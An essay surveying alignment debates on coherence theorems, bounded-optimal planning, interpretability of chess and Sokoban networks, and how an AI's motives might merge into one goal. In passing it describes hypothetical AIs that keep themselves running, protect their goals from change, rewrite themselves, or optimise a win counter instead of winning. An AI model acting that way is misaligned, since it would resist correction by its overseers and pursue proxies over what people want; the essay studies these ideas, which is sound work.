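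The utility function that fitted the machine that always turns left has a counterpart for any behaviour. Let a history $h$ record everything that an agent observes and does, and let $\pi$ be the rule that the agent in fact follows. Define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that } \pi \text{ prescribes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ gets the maximum, 1, whatever it believes about the world. Preferences based on $U_\pi$ also satisfy all four axioms, because preferences based on any utility function over histories do. On this reading, nothing an agent does can violate the axioms, and a money pump cannot show that it has lost anything.

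To say that Ruth lost three dollars, we have to assume that she cares about which painting and how much money she ends up with, and not about how she got there. Gustafsson deals with this by treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. That may be reasonable in a theory of rationality, but an AI could care about a difference even if Gustafsson would consider it irrational to do so.

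People who want to predict an AI can instead assume that its utility function is fairly simple. Suppose we have watched a machine make twenty yes-or-no choices. A utility function that rewards exactly this sequence takes as long to write down as the list of choices, and it doesn't help us predict the twenty-first. A function that counts the chess games the machine wins is short and applies to situations we haven't seen.

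The utility function has to concern what happens in the world, however the agent brings it about, as well as being simple, because a function that rewards always turning left is also simple. Bales considers an agent that gains one unit of utility for each chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many. Such an agent would probably have a use for more resources and a reason to keep itself running. This prediction is informative, but it depends on knowing what the agent wants. Bales wonders whether we would then learn more from that knowledge than from the expected-utility model.

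The commenter, who was probably Shah, similarly wrote that coherence theorems alone cannot show that AI is dangerous, because one must also argue that the AI will have goals. He thought there were plausible arguments for this, but that they did not come from coherence. AI Impacts likewise limits the coherence arguments to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart, though it holds that such creatures are under some pressure to become more goal-directed.

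### Robert's forty decisions

Another example in Yudkowsky's essay shows how little we can infer from the argument about what goes on inside an agent. Robert runs a hospital on a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. One option costs $1 million and saves one life, while another costs $10,000 and saves a hundred. If Robert cannot save more lives by moving money between options, we can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, such as $500,000. This is exact only if the options are small compared with the budget. Yudkowsky stresses that he has proved nothing about Robert's psychology. Robert may find it distasteful to price a life and never think of a number.

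Suppose Robert can fund any combination of forty options, which gives $2^{40}$ possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. He can accept every option that saves a life for less than $500,000 and reject the rest, which takes only forty comparisons. No other combination that costs the same or less saves more lives, so he chooses as if he had searched every combination.

At most, then, the argument could establish the claim about description, and only approximately, for an agent that cares about outcomes and operates where inconsistency leads to large losses. It does not support the claim that the agent chooses by scoring every plan. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, also expected self-improving systems to represent their goals internally as explicit utility functions. He argued that a machine that rewrites itself must know exactly what its goals are if it is to preserve them. But an agent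 can have an explicit utility function and still search locally, as Turner's diamond-maker does.

The argument gives no support to the claim about aim. Yudkowsky explicitly denies having shown that utility is a separate thing to pursue in place of everything else one wants. Omohundro's talk describes a chess robot that counts its wins in an internal register. One such robot might want to win games, while another might want only to raise the count. Both robots, like both men called Bill, could have consistent preferences and refuse every losing trade.

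## Chess and puzzle programs with limited time to think

An agent can avoid making losing trades without scoring every plan, but it might need to score every plan to beat a rival. Wei Dai expected an AI that searches almost exhaustively to win a fair fight against one that does not, so he hoped for a kind of alignment that would allow such a search.

Turner replied that the search wastes computation, and that defending the agent's evaluation against the search wastes more. He wrote that if he used his own judgement to search every possible plan, he would have to consider the ideas that would frighten him most and make sure he didn't rate any of them unusually highly.

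Wei Dai asked whether an agent that refuses to consider some plans is still maximising over the rest. Turner thought it was not. He considers at most three plans in most planning sessions, and he attributes most of the work of planning to the habits of thought that suggest them.

Another commenter, probably Charles Foster, imagined the error report of a program that crashes while scoring every plan. He noticed that the program predicts what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it generated plans by method Y. A program that made the second kind of prediction would reject exhaustive search for the same reason as Hebbar's evaluator, because it would expect the winning plan to be one that its grader scores too highly.

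### The price of another plan

Comparing methods of thinking requires some measure of what thinking is worth. Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating a computation as an action with costs and benefits. If $a$ is what the agent would do now and $a_c$ is what it would do after computation $c$, then the value of the computation is

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[U(a_c) - U(a)\big] - \text{cost}(c).$$

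A computation has no value if it cannot change the agent's decision, even if the agent would learn a lot from it. For example, a chess player with only one legal move gains nothing by thinking about which move to play.

Suppose that plan values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, that a planner sees the true value of each plan it examines, and that examining a plan subtracts 0.2 from the value the planner ends up with.

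| Plans examined | Average value of the best | Gain from the last plan | Total cost | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | – | 0.2 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.13 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.01 | 6.0 | −3.96 |

The third plan is the last one that adds more value than the penalty for examining it, so three is the best fixed number. A planner that examined a thousand plans would find one with a value of 3.24 but incur a penalty of 200. This example has no fooling plans, so the wide search does worse only because of the penalty for examining so many plans.

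If examining each plan lowered utility by only 0.01, the best number to examine would be about forty. Wei Dai is therefore right that agents should search more widely as computation gets cheaper. But if examining each plan lowers utility at all and there are enough plans, the agent does best to stop before examining them all.

The planner can do better by deciding when to stop based on the plans it has found. If the supply of plans is unlimited, the best rule here is to take the first plan worth more than about 0.49. The planner then examines 3.2 plans on average and gets an average result of 0.49, nearly twice what it gets by examining a fixed number of plans. It behaves like a satisficer, except that its threshold comes from a calculation that accounts for the time spent examining plans.

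That calculation maximises expected utility, taking into account the utility lost by thinking for longer. The planner can therefore be described as maximising expected utility, but it does not follow the procedure of comparing all plans, because it leaves almost all of them unexamined.

Working out a stopping rule also takes thought, and an agent that tried to choose the best way of choosing a stopping rule might never act. Russell and Wefald dealt with this by using rough estimates, for instance by valuing each computation as if it were the last one before acting. In 1995 Russell and Devika Subramanian moved the maximising out of the agent altogether. They called a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would do better on average:

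$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E)$$

Here $L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the average utility the machine gets in environment $E$ when it runs program $\ell$. One of their examples was a machine that has to sort letters before a deadline. Its program need not calculate expected utilities. It could be a list of fixed rules, as long as no other program in $L_M$ sorts the mail better before the deadline.

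The definition still contains an argmax, but over programs instead of plans, and the designer or the training process has to search for the best program. If a fair contest requires equal machines, the best competitor against a given opponent is by definition the bounded-optimal program. That program will search exhaustively only when there are few plans or computation takes almost no time.

### What search adds to a chess program

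Chess is a convenient test because both players have limited time. A position has about thirty legal moves on average, so there are around $10^{118}$ ways for the two players to make forty moves each, and no program examines more than a tiny fraction of them.

The programs AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combine a neural network with search. The network outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability based on how promising it looks, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. In the terms used for Nora's afternoon, the policy is the actor that suggests options and the value is the grader. A program can also play from either output alone, which let Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues measure what search adds. Their 2024 paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, reports Elo ratings calculated from games between the programs. A lead of 400 Elo points means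 scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

| | Policy alone | Value alone | With a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela plays the move with the highest probability when it uses only its policy. When it uses only its value estimates, it evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off, which is an exhaustive search of about thirty moves. The full search gains Leela 440 points over the value estimates alone and 566 over the policy alone. So with the same knowledge, a player that searches beats one that relies on habit, which supports Wei Dai's view.

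However, the winning search is very small. Each of its 400 simulations adds about one position to those the program has examined. If both players have thirty legal moves at each turn, there are 900 ways to play one move each and 810,000 ways to play two moves each, so the search cannot cover even every reply to every first move.

The policy decides where those simulations go. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the rule for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which AlphaZero developed. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

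$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

until it reaches a position it has not seen. $Q(s,a)$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after playing $a$ in position $s$, $P(s,a)$ is the policy's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the program has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The network then evaluates the new position, and the program updates the averages along the way. The second term gives a bonus to moves that look promising but have had few visits.

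Take three moves after a hundred simulations, with $c = 1$:

| Move | Policy probability | Visits | Average value | Total with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.624 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.650 |
| C | 0.001 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.305 |

The next simulation goes to B, although A has the better average. If the averages stayed the same, the program would not visit C a second time until it had run about 250,000 simulations. It can therefore easily miss a strong move to which the policy gives a low probability. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

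A chess program keeps improving as it runs more simulations (visits) per move, well beyond the first few hundred. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested one network against the same opponent, changing only the number of visits. The program's share of the points rose from 32% at 200 visits to 75% at 1,600, and each doubling was worth about 81 Elo points over most of that range. At 600 visits, the program picked the same move as its own 10,000-visit search in only 72.4% of positions.

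When each doubling of visits adds the same number of points, each extra visit adds less than the one before. After $N$ visits, one more adds roughly $117/N$ points, which is 0.29 at 400 visits and 0.07 at 1,600. If saving the time for one visit would add a tenth of a point later in the game, the program should stop at about 1,200 visits and move.

Choosing which positions to examine can matter more than examining more of them. When David Silver and colleagues matched AlphaZero against the program Stockfish in 2018, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 games out of a thousand and lost 6, though it ran on specialised hardware. Stockfish has since overtaken Leela, a program modelled on AlphaZero. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. Stockfish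 now has a fast neural network of its own, but it still relies on examining very many positions.

One commenter on Turner and Baker's essay doubted that anything other than argmax-style reasoning could reach superhuman intelligence. Whether chess supports this view depends on what counts as approximating exhaustive search. If examining a few hundred well-chosen positions counts, then Wei Dai's prediction holds in chess, but it no longer implies that the winner will find whatever plan its grader overrates most. Turner warned against calling such thinking "restricted argmax" because the label obscures the part that chooses what to consider.

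Chess tests only half of Turner's reply. It shows how much computation wide search takes, but a chess program hardly needs to guard against errors in its evaluation. Its world model is exact because the rules are known, and a line of play that the network rates too highly tends to look worse once the search follows it further and reaches a lost piece or a checkmate. An agent planning in the real world has no such exact check on its predictions.

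Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Without any search, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Stockfish needed 8,864 days of computing time to produce the 15 billion evaluations the network learned from. In the tournament, the network scored 2299, well below the 2711 of the version of Stockfish that produced its training data. Leela's policy also learns from the results of earlier searches. A program can therefore play well without searching, but in these cases it relies on a compressed and slightly worse copy of the results of earlier searches.

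### A puzzle program that draws its own routes

A network without a search program might still have learned to plan internally. Researchers have looked for such planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level is lost.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues built a type of network that learns to play Sokoban well from rewards alone. It repeats its internal computation several times before each move, but it has no built-in model of what its moves will do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether such a network plans. It defines planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result.

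The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it. Both did far better when given the network's activity than when given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets.

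The routes change while the network is still computing. They grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaces a short route that turns out to be blocked with a longer one. Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels and found that the routes matched its later moves more closely as the wait went on.

The researchers altered these routes to show that the network acts on them. They built levels with a short way and a long way to the same goal, then added activity meaning "never" along the short way and a direction at the start of the long one. The network took the long way in 90% to 99% of the levels that tested the player's path, depending on which layer they altered, and in 56% to 81% of those that tested a box's path. Similar changes using random probes succeeded at most about a third of the time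 on average.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a closely related network. It keeps several grids of numbers the size of the board, and a high number on one of them means, for example, "a box on this square will go right". Building a route takes four kinds of step:

- Boxes, targets and the player's position start short pieces of route on neighbouring squares.
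- Learned weights extend each piece by a square or so at a time, usually straight ahead, and otherwise round a corner.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
- Where two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased the memory held in the 59 grids that store routes, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route grids lowered it by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 other grids lowered it by 10.5%. The researchers also improved the network's planning by manually strengthening the extending weights by 40%. It then solved a level forty squares wide, although it had trained on boards ten squares wide.

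This is a kind of local search. The network extends several partial plans at once, which either join up or are dropped. Unlike Turner's diamond-maker, it never has a complete plan to compare with a slightly altered one. No part of the mechanism lists the possible routes.

The network also appears to use extra steps to gain time to think. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, noticed that it sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation before it commits itself, and they showed that training encourages this. In the usual scoring, each step loses 0.1 points and solving a level earns 10, so three extra steps raise the expected score if they increase the chance of success by more than about three percentage points. Training can reinforce the habit because it raised the score on average, even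 if the network never calculates this trade-off.

### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela's policy also does some planning in a single pass, before any search begins. For *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy solves and a weaker network does not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player then makes a decisive third move. Leela's network stores information separately for each square, so the researchers could alter the information for one square at a time.

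Researchers replaced the activity on a single square in a chess-playing neural network with activity from a slightly different position, then measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right first move. On the square where the third move would land, this change would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. On the most sensitive of the unrelated squares, it would reduce it only to about 37%. A probe could also read the third move from the network's activity 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a copy with random weights.

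Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves, and that in some positions it processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

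In a later study, *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the activity of a newer Leela network into thousands of simpler features and found the hundred that most influenced each of its top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only about 7% of their features. In positions where one move clearly stood out, they shared less than 2%. The network therefore seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel.

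Some features track how well the game is going. One is active mainly in positions the network rates as likely wins (90% precision), and another mainly in positions it rates as likely losses (83% precision). These figures don't show whether the network's choice of move depends on the features.

Lin and colleagues also describe a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 29% and another move, a pawn capture, 36%. When the researchers removed one of White's own pawns, which plays no part in the checkmate, the probability of the winning move rose to 92%. They traced the original low probability to features related to defence.

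Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that failures like this are common. They converted the activity at each layer of the network into a choice of move, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer chooses the right move but the final output does not. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues discovered still works in these positions, but the last layers then shift away from sacrifices and towards safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to weaken its response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

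In 97% of these puzzles, Leela's value output rates the position after the right move above the position after the move that the policy chooses. The policy chooses without running the value output on either position. This is the paper's most telling result for the claim about procedure, because it shows that a strong player with a grader available often makes a first choice other than the move the grader would rate highest.

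Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training data on each puzzle, and on average it put 93% of its visits on the right move. This suggests that the training data did not favour the safer move in these positions. The preference for safety is probably a habit that helped in ordinary games but causes mistakes in rare positions. The final layers do much more good than harm overall, since a player using only the first twelve of the fifteen layers would be more than a thousand Elo points weaker. With enough search, the full program also finds the forgotten moves, but it takes longer because the policy gives them low probability.

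### Boxes on targets, or points

Taufeeque and colleagues think they have found a mesa-optimiser, alignment researchers' term for an agent that pursues a learned goal by internal reasoning. They compare the numbers on the route grids to a value function, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the agent chooses the route with the higher number when two routes conflict.

The resemblance is only partial, because what the network learned to pursue is not an exact internal copy of its reward. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, so an exact copy would give longer routes lower numbers, but the grids do not record length. The network usually takes the shorter route because a shorter chain connects box and target sooner and suppresses the longer one. The researchers could make it take the longer route by interfering with this process.

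That is some evidence against the idea that training on points produces an agent whose goal is points. The content of the representations is also some evidence against it, since they concern boxes, squares, routes and future moves. The map test is to find where in an agent's world model its goal lies, and on that test both networks look more like value-child than evaluation-child.

This is weak evidence, though, because nobody in these studies looked for a representation of the grader, and the Sokoban researchers could not interpret 21 of their network's 96 grids. A grader-optimiser would also have no reason to play these games differently. In Sokoban, it could earn the points for putting boxes on targets only by putting them there, and a chess network can only move pieces. Omohundro described two chess robots, one with the goal of winning and one with the goal of only a high count of wins.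 They would make the same moves until somebody gave them access to the counter.

A researcher could try to distinguish the two aims with a Sokoban level containing a pattern of squares that produces high numbers on the route grids but leads no box to a target. If the network pushed boxes towards the pattern, it might be optimising for the high numbers, but it might equally have misidentified the pattern as a target.

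## A mind with several motives that can revise itself

The Sokoban network has one task, but people want many things, and not all at the same time. Turner and Pope think this comes from how people learn. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The sight is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, and this creates a shard for friendship.

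A person built like this may not be maximising anything. But she can think about her motives and try to change them, and an AI might be able to edit itself far more thoroughly. If every such agent eventually rebuilt itself around one utility function, the sceptic who asked Turner what else a smart agent could be doing would be right in the long run.

### One fixed goal in charge

*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* points out that people who worry about AI often imagine one with a single final goal that nothing it learns can change. In this picture, an outer process aimed at the goal decides when to use the AI's abilities, such as planning or playing chess. A follow-up by nostalgebraist (2022), *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, calls such an AI a wrapper-mind. A wrapper-mind's preferences must be permanent, though they can be inconsistent.

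People are the main counterexample. They became far more capable than other apes without becoming wrapper-minds, which have a permanent goal, and they often welcome changes in their goals. nostalgebraist describes someone who loves spaceships at eight, studies astronautical engineering at eighteen and is a physicist by thirty. A wrapper-mind would use the physicist's abilities to serve the eight-year-old's idea of a spaceship. It would also protect that idea from change, but this doesn't explain how it came to have a permanent goal.

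Charlie Steiner, one of the commenters, replied that designers who want a goal to develop can program in that development, and that the goal and its programmed changes would together still be equivalent to some fixed goal. This is true only in the sense that the machine that always turns left maximises a utility function. Donald Hobson objected that a changeable goal might not change the way a person's does. His example was an AI that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and then makes staples.

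Vladimir Nesov agreed that human values are not like a wrapper-mind's goal, but he expected that people, or AI systems like them, would still do well to build wrapper-minds eventually to manage the universe. The usual reason is that anything less efficient would waste enormous resources. Turner doubted that wrapper-minds achieve goals best, at least if they work by searching all plans for the highest score.

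### How habits might turn into a goal

Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, accepts that learned minds start out as bundles of habits, but he does not expect them to stay that way. In his model in *Value Formation*, each habit takes part of the world model as input and outputs a recommended action. When the environment becomes too complex for fixed habits, training adds a general planner, which takes a description of a desired state and works out how to bring it about. The habits give the planner its tasks at first, but the planner later begins to study the habits themselves.

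Suppose a camper hears crunching sounds in a forest at night and feels alarmed without knowing why. Thinking about it afterwards, she realises the alarm protects her from ambush by predators. She can now plan ahead, for instance by camping away from waterfalls that would drown out such sounds. She can also treat avoiding ambushes as a clue to a broader goal, such as avoiding death. Ruthenis thinks this process continues until the mind has one overall goal, or a short list of goals with settled trade-offs.

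When goals conflict, his planner adds up how strongly each habit reacts and tries to keep the expected total low. In symbols, it maximises the expected value of

$$U(s) = -\sum_i A_i\big(|x_i(s)-t_i|\big)$$

where $s$ is a state of the world, $x_i(s)$ is the quantity that goal $i$ concerns, $t_i$ is its target, and $A_i$ is the strength of the reaction, which grows with the distance from the target.

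He gives several reasons why a mind would move in this direction. If different habits keep taking over, the mind works against itself and others can exploit it. Going through a long list of habits before every decision is slow. General goals also apply in unfamiliar places, where nothing may trigger a specific habit.

The result depends on the order in which the mind combines its motives. A person may enjoy pictures of spiders and facts about them but panic when one is near. If she lives in a country with few spiders, she may decide that she likes them. After moving somewhere with many, she might revise this to liking them at a distance. If she had grown up there, she might only have concluded that they are quite interesting but frightening.

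A motive can also disappear when a mind revises itself. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows, concludes that he really values status, and happily exchanges the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. He fears that an AI that likes people might decide in the same way that people were only an example of something more abstract, and replace them with something else.

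Turner did not see why the habits would lose control to the planner, which could remain a tool that the motives use. He argued that a motive to care for people would not lead the agent to seek plans in which people die. He also objected to a planner that brings the world as close as possible to a target. If he asked such a planner for ice cream within three hours, it might spend all his money hiring friends to buy it from different places. Ruthenis replied that the planner also counts the time and effort it uses, so for something as minor as ice cream it would settle for a familiar shortcut.

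Ruthenis thought people might be grader-optimisers. He said that if we all had magical devices for answering questions, we would constantly ask them for the best plan. He added that we would want the device to interpret the request faithfully. That makes it different from Nora's envelope, which holds only the plan that her gut would rate highest.

### Two motives in one workshop

The argument from efficiency doesn't depend on the details of Ruthenis's model. Suppose an AI has one motive for making diamonds and another for making ice cream, and the two control its workshop on alternate days. Each day the AI has 50 units of effort, and it spends 10 of them removing the equipment used for the other motive.

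| Over two days | Effort on diamonds | Effort on ice cream | Effort on undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Dividing the workshop in half | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Dividing the workshop serves both motives better than their conflict did. Saying that they "strike a bargain" is shorthand for the AI adopting a lasting plan with this benefit.

The two motives can divide the 20 units saved in different ways. Both gain from any division that leaves each with more than 40, and the stronger one may get more. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay similarly argued that if one of two warring wrapper-minds has a 60% chance of winning, they can split the universe 60/40 instead of fighting.

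An AI that divides everything in half does not yet have a utility function. Suppose it acquires two more workshops, each with 100 units of effort. A unit of effort makes one diamond or one tub of ice cream in workshop A, and one diamond or three tubs in workshop B.

| Arrangement | Diamonds | Tubs |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each workshop for each motive | 100 | 200 |
| All of A and a fifth of B for diamonds, the rest for ice cream | 120 | 240 |

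The second arrangement gives both motives 20% more. It values a diamond at three tubs in both workshops, and it maximises $3D + C$, where $D$ is the number of diamonds and $C$ the number of tubs. The separate bargains wasted output because they implied a different exchange rate in each workshop. Like Wentworth and Lorell's committee, the motives do better with one agreement that covers everything they expect to face.

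### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining the preferences of a group of people, and it applies equally well to motives. It has three conditions:

- Each motive's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so each has a utility function $u_i$.
- The agent's overall preferences satisfy the same axioms, and everyone uses the same probabilities.
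- If every motive likes lottery $X$ at least as much as $Y$, so does the agent, and if one of them also strictly prefers $X$, the agent does too.

There are then positive weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$ such that

$$U(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,u_i(X) + c$$

represents the agent's preferences.

To see why, we can describe each lottery by a list of its utilities, one for each motive. If two lotteries have the same list, they are equally good by every motive, so the agent must be indifferent between them. $U$ therefore depends only on the list. A fair coin toss between two lotteries has a list halfway between theirs, and because the agent maximises expected utility, the toss's $U$ is also halfway between theirs. The same holds for any other odds, so $U$ must be a weighted sum of the motives' utilities plus a constant.

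The theorem does not determine the weights, and they can heavily favour one motive. Their size also depends on the units used for each motive's utility, so equal weights are not automatically fair.

Even a complete merger of this kind would support only the claim about description. The AI can choose its output with one comparison in each workshop, without scoring all plans. It values diamonds and ice cream, not the number $3D + C$.

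### Where the conditions may fail

The theorem assumes that the agent as a whole maximises expected utility. It establishes what form the utility function must take, but not that a mind with several motives will acquire such a function.

A mind with several motives might not maximise expected utility if it treats those motives fairly. Suppose a woman has a free evening and two equally weighted motives, one to practise the violin and the other to see friends. A weighted sum gives the same score to practising, going out and tossing a coin to decide. But she might strictly prefer the coin toss to either certain evening, because it gives each motive a chance, and that preference would violate the independence axiom. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

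Motives may also disagree about the facts. Suppose the diamond motive is 90% confident of a cold summer and the ice-cream motive is 90% confident of a warm one. Both would agree to give the whole workshop to diamonds if the summer is cold and to ice cream if it is warm, since each expects 90% of the output instead of half. After that summer, whichever motive had predicted the weather correctly would control everything, so no fixed weights would describe the agent's priorities. A mind with a single world model avoids this, unless its motives distort the model, as fear sometimes does.

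The bargain also has to last. An AI controlled by one motive can agree to reserve half the workshop for another, then use all of it for the first motive the next day, unless something in the AI enforces the agreement. The AI can help prevent this by rewriting itself so that it can no longer break the agreement. But a motive that develops later was not included in the bargain, and it may lead the AI to try to change the terms.

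Some people who expect a bargain still think it matters which kind of mind we build. Quintin Pope thought that maximising expected utility on behalf of people would look like a bargain among all their values rather than a narrow idea of what they "really" want. Another commenter, interstice, said that such a bargain might be equivalent to some wrapper-mind's goal, but thought that building the wrapper-mind directly was more dangerous, because a small error in its utility function could destroy everything of value. Humanlike minds with slightly wrong motives, in interstice's view, might still reach an acceptable bargain. Ruthenis's example of the vain man is a reason to doubt this, because a motive for people's welfare might not survive the process that leads to the bargain.

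### Can anyone maximise a habit?

Turner claimed, about the liking for candy, that it is a type error to maximise a value. His claim is also an objection to combining values into a weighted sum. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem assign a number to each outcome, but a shard may not rank outcomes at all. If it is like the habit of looking both ways before crossing the road, it gives no ordering of futures to maximise.

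Such a value may give little guidance in unusual cases, as a parent's love shows. nostalgebraist asks whether a mother who believes she loves her child unconditionally would still love it if a machine gave it Napoleon's mind. Turner thinks that if she says no, her value has not changed, and she has only learned more about when it is active. He adds that her love does not sort every possible being into those that count as her child and those that don't. But Harsanyi's theorem requires each motive to rank every lottery, including lotteries between cases like these.

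The objection shows that we can't simply add shards together, but it leaves open whether an agent could replace its shards with utilities. Ruthenis's model describes how it might do so. Turner asked him what a unified goal would mean for a network with a diamond shard and an ice-cream shard. Ruthenis answered that the network would work out acceptable trade-offs and maximise a weighted sum of the two. He conceded that it might not want as much of both as possible, since its desire for ice cream could stop at, say, a thousand tubs. Even then, he expected the network to maximise its chance of reaching that limit, or the time it spent there.

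Turner prefers to think of utility as a measure for choosing between options, such as diamonds and ice cream, when both are available. An agent can use a consistent measure in its everyday choices without trying to fill the universe with whatever scores highest on it.

Ruthenis admits that the same habits may be compatible with several final goals. In the spider case, for example, the woman's feelings do not determine whether she should end up liking spiders. If an agent has to settle such questions to have a utility function, its original motives only partly explain the function it ends up with.

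### The golden laptop

One motive might prevail by exploiting another's weaknesses. In Turner's example, one motive presents a golden laptop to win another's support. He expects internal bargaining to end this kind of exploitation.

Comparing the effort involved suggests why. Suppose a person has one motive to work and another that responds to anything shiny. Gilding the laptop takes 10 units of effort and satisfies the second motive as much as 4 units spent on it directly. Both motives would be better served by a deal in which the person works for the day and spends 7 units on the second motive. The deal takes 3 fewer units from the first motive than gilding would, and gives the second the equivalent of 3 more.

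This works if the planner can find the better deal and hold the motives to it. A trick that uses almost no resources would be harder to replace with a deal, because giving it up saves little. The tricked motive would then need some other protection, such as a third motive against self-deception.

Ruthenis expects bargaining between motives to create a related danger. He imagines an AI that cares about people but does not mind if someone loses a thumb, and that also has a weaker, sadistic desire for such injuries. A planner looking for ways to satisfy both motives would find that tearing off thumbs satisfies the weaker one without conflicting with the stronger. He calls the example unrealistic, but it raises a serious problem for Turner's view that values need not withstand attack because the agent does not search for their flaws. An agent that honestly searches for a plan to suit all its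 motives may still find one that exploits the gaps in each.

A commenter on *Value Formation* asked why existing motives would allow the planner to merge them, since some would lose by it. Ruthenis answered that many motives do not involve planning that far ahead. The urge to escape death, for example, produces a plan for the present danger but has no bearing on the person's moral philosophy. Other motives may have the support of another motive. A wish to be healthy might favour removing a taste for crisps, but a more general wish to enjoy life could preserve it.

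*Broad picture of human values* suggests that a motive that can identify itself in the world model will oppose plans that would eliminate it. For example, people often like parts of their own personality and resist changing them. A crippling fear of spiders lacks this protection, so someone who has it may go into therapy to get rid of it.

Ruthenis also granted that the merging can stop early. Deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, may keep a rule against killing instead of replacing it with the goal of saving as many lives as possible. He wondered whether designers could make an AI that stopped at a similar point. His account therefore allows for people who reflect on their values and still do not end up with one goal, though he regards such cases as departures from the more efficient outcome.

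### What training might favour

Ruthenis has another argument, which is more about training than reflection. Suppose training rewards an agent according to a formula $R$, in environments so varied that no fixed set of habits does well in all of them. He argued in his defence of wrapper-minds that training will favour an agent that keeps directing itself towards $R$, because any other goal will sometimes lead it away from $R$.

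A commenter on *In defense of wrapper minds*, probably Charles Foster, thought this confused the structure of an agent's motives with their content. An agent that wants something else and pursues $R$ only as long as it has to would do just as well in training. Adapting to new environments doesn't require a permanent top-level goal either. An agent with several motives could use a general planner when it met something unfamiliar, store the new habits that resulted, and carry on as before. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but the planning ability it produced can serve almost any goal.

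Ruthenis replied that training would build such a planner only if it helped achieve $R$, so the planner would at least start out aiming roughly at $R$. But he agreed that it might end up with a different goal, and he had no firm view on whether it would take the form of a fixed wrapper. With these concessions, his argument gives some reason to expect capable agents to have general planning ability, but much less reason to expect them to have a single goal.

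One answer to *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes the alternative to fixed goals as a spread of possible goals that depends on the situation and changes as the system encounters new situations. Its author expects complex training to produce uncertainty about values by default, but doubts that people could persuade a much smarter AI by talking to it.

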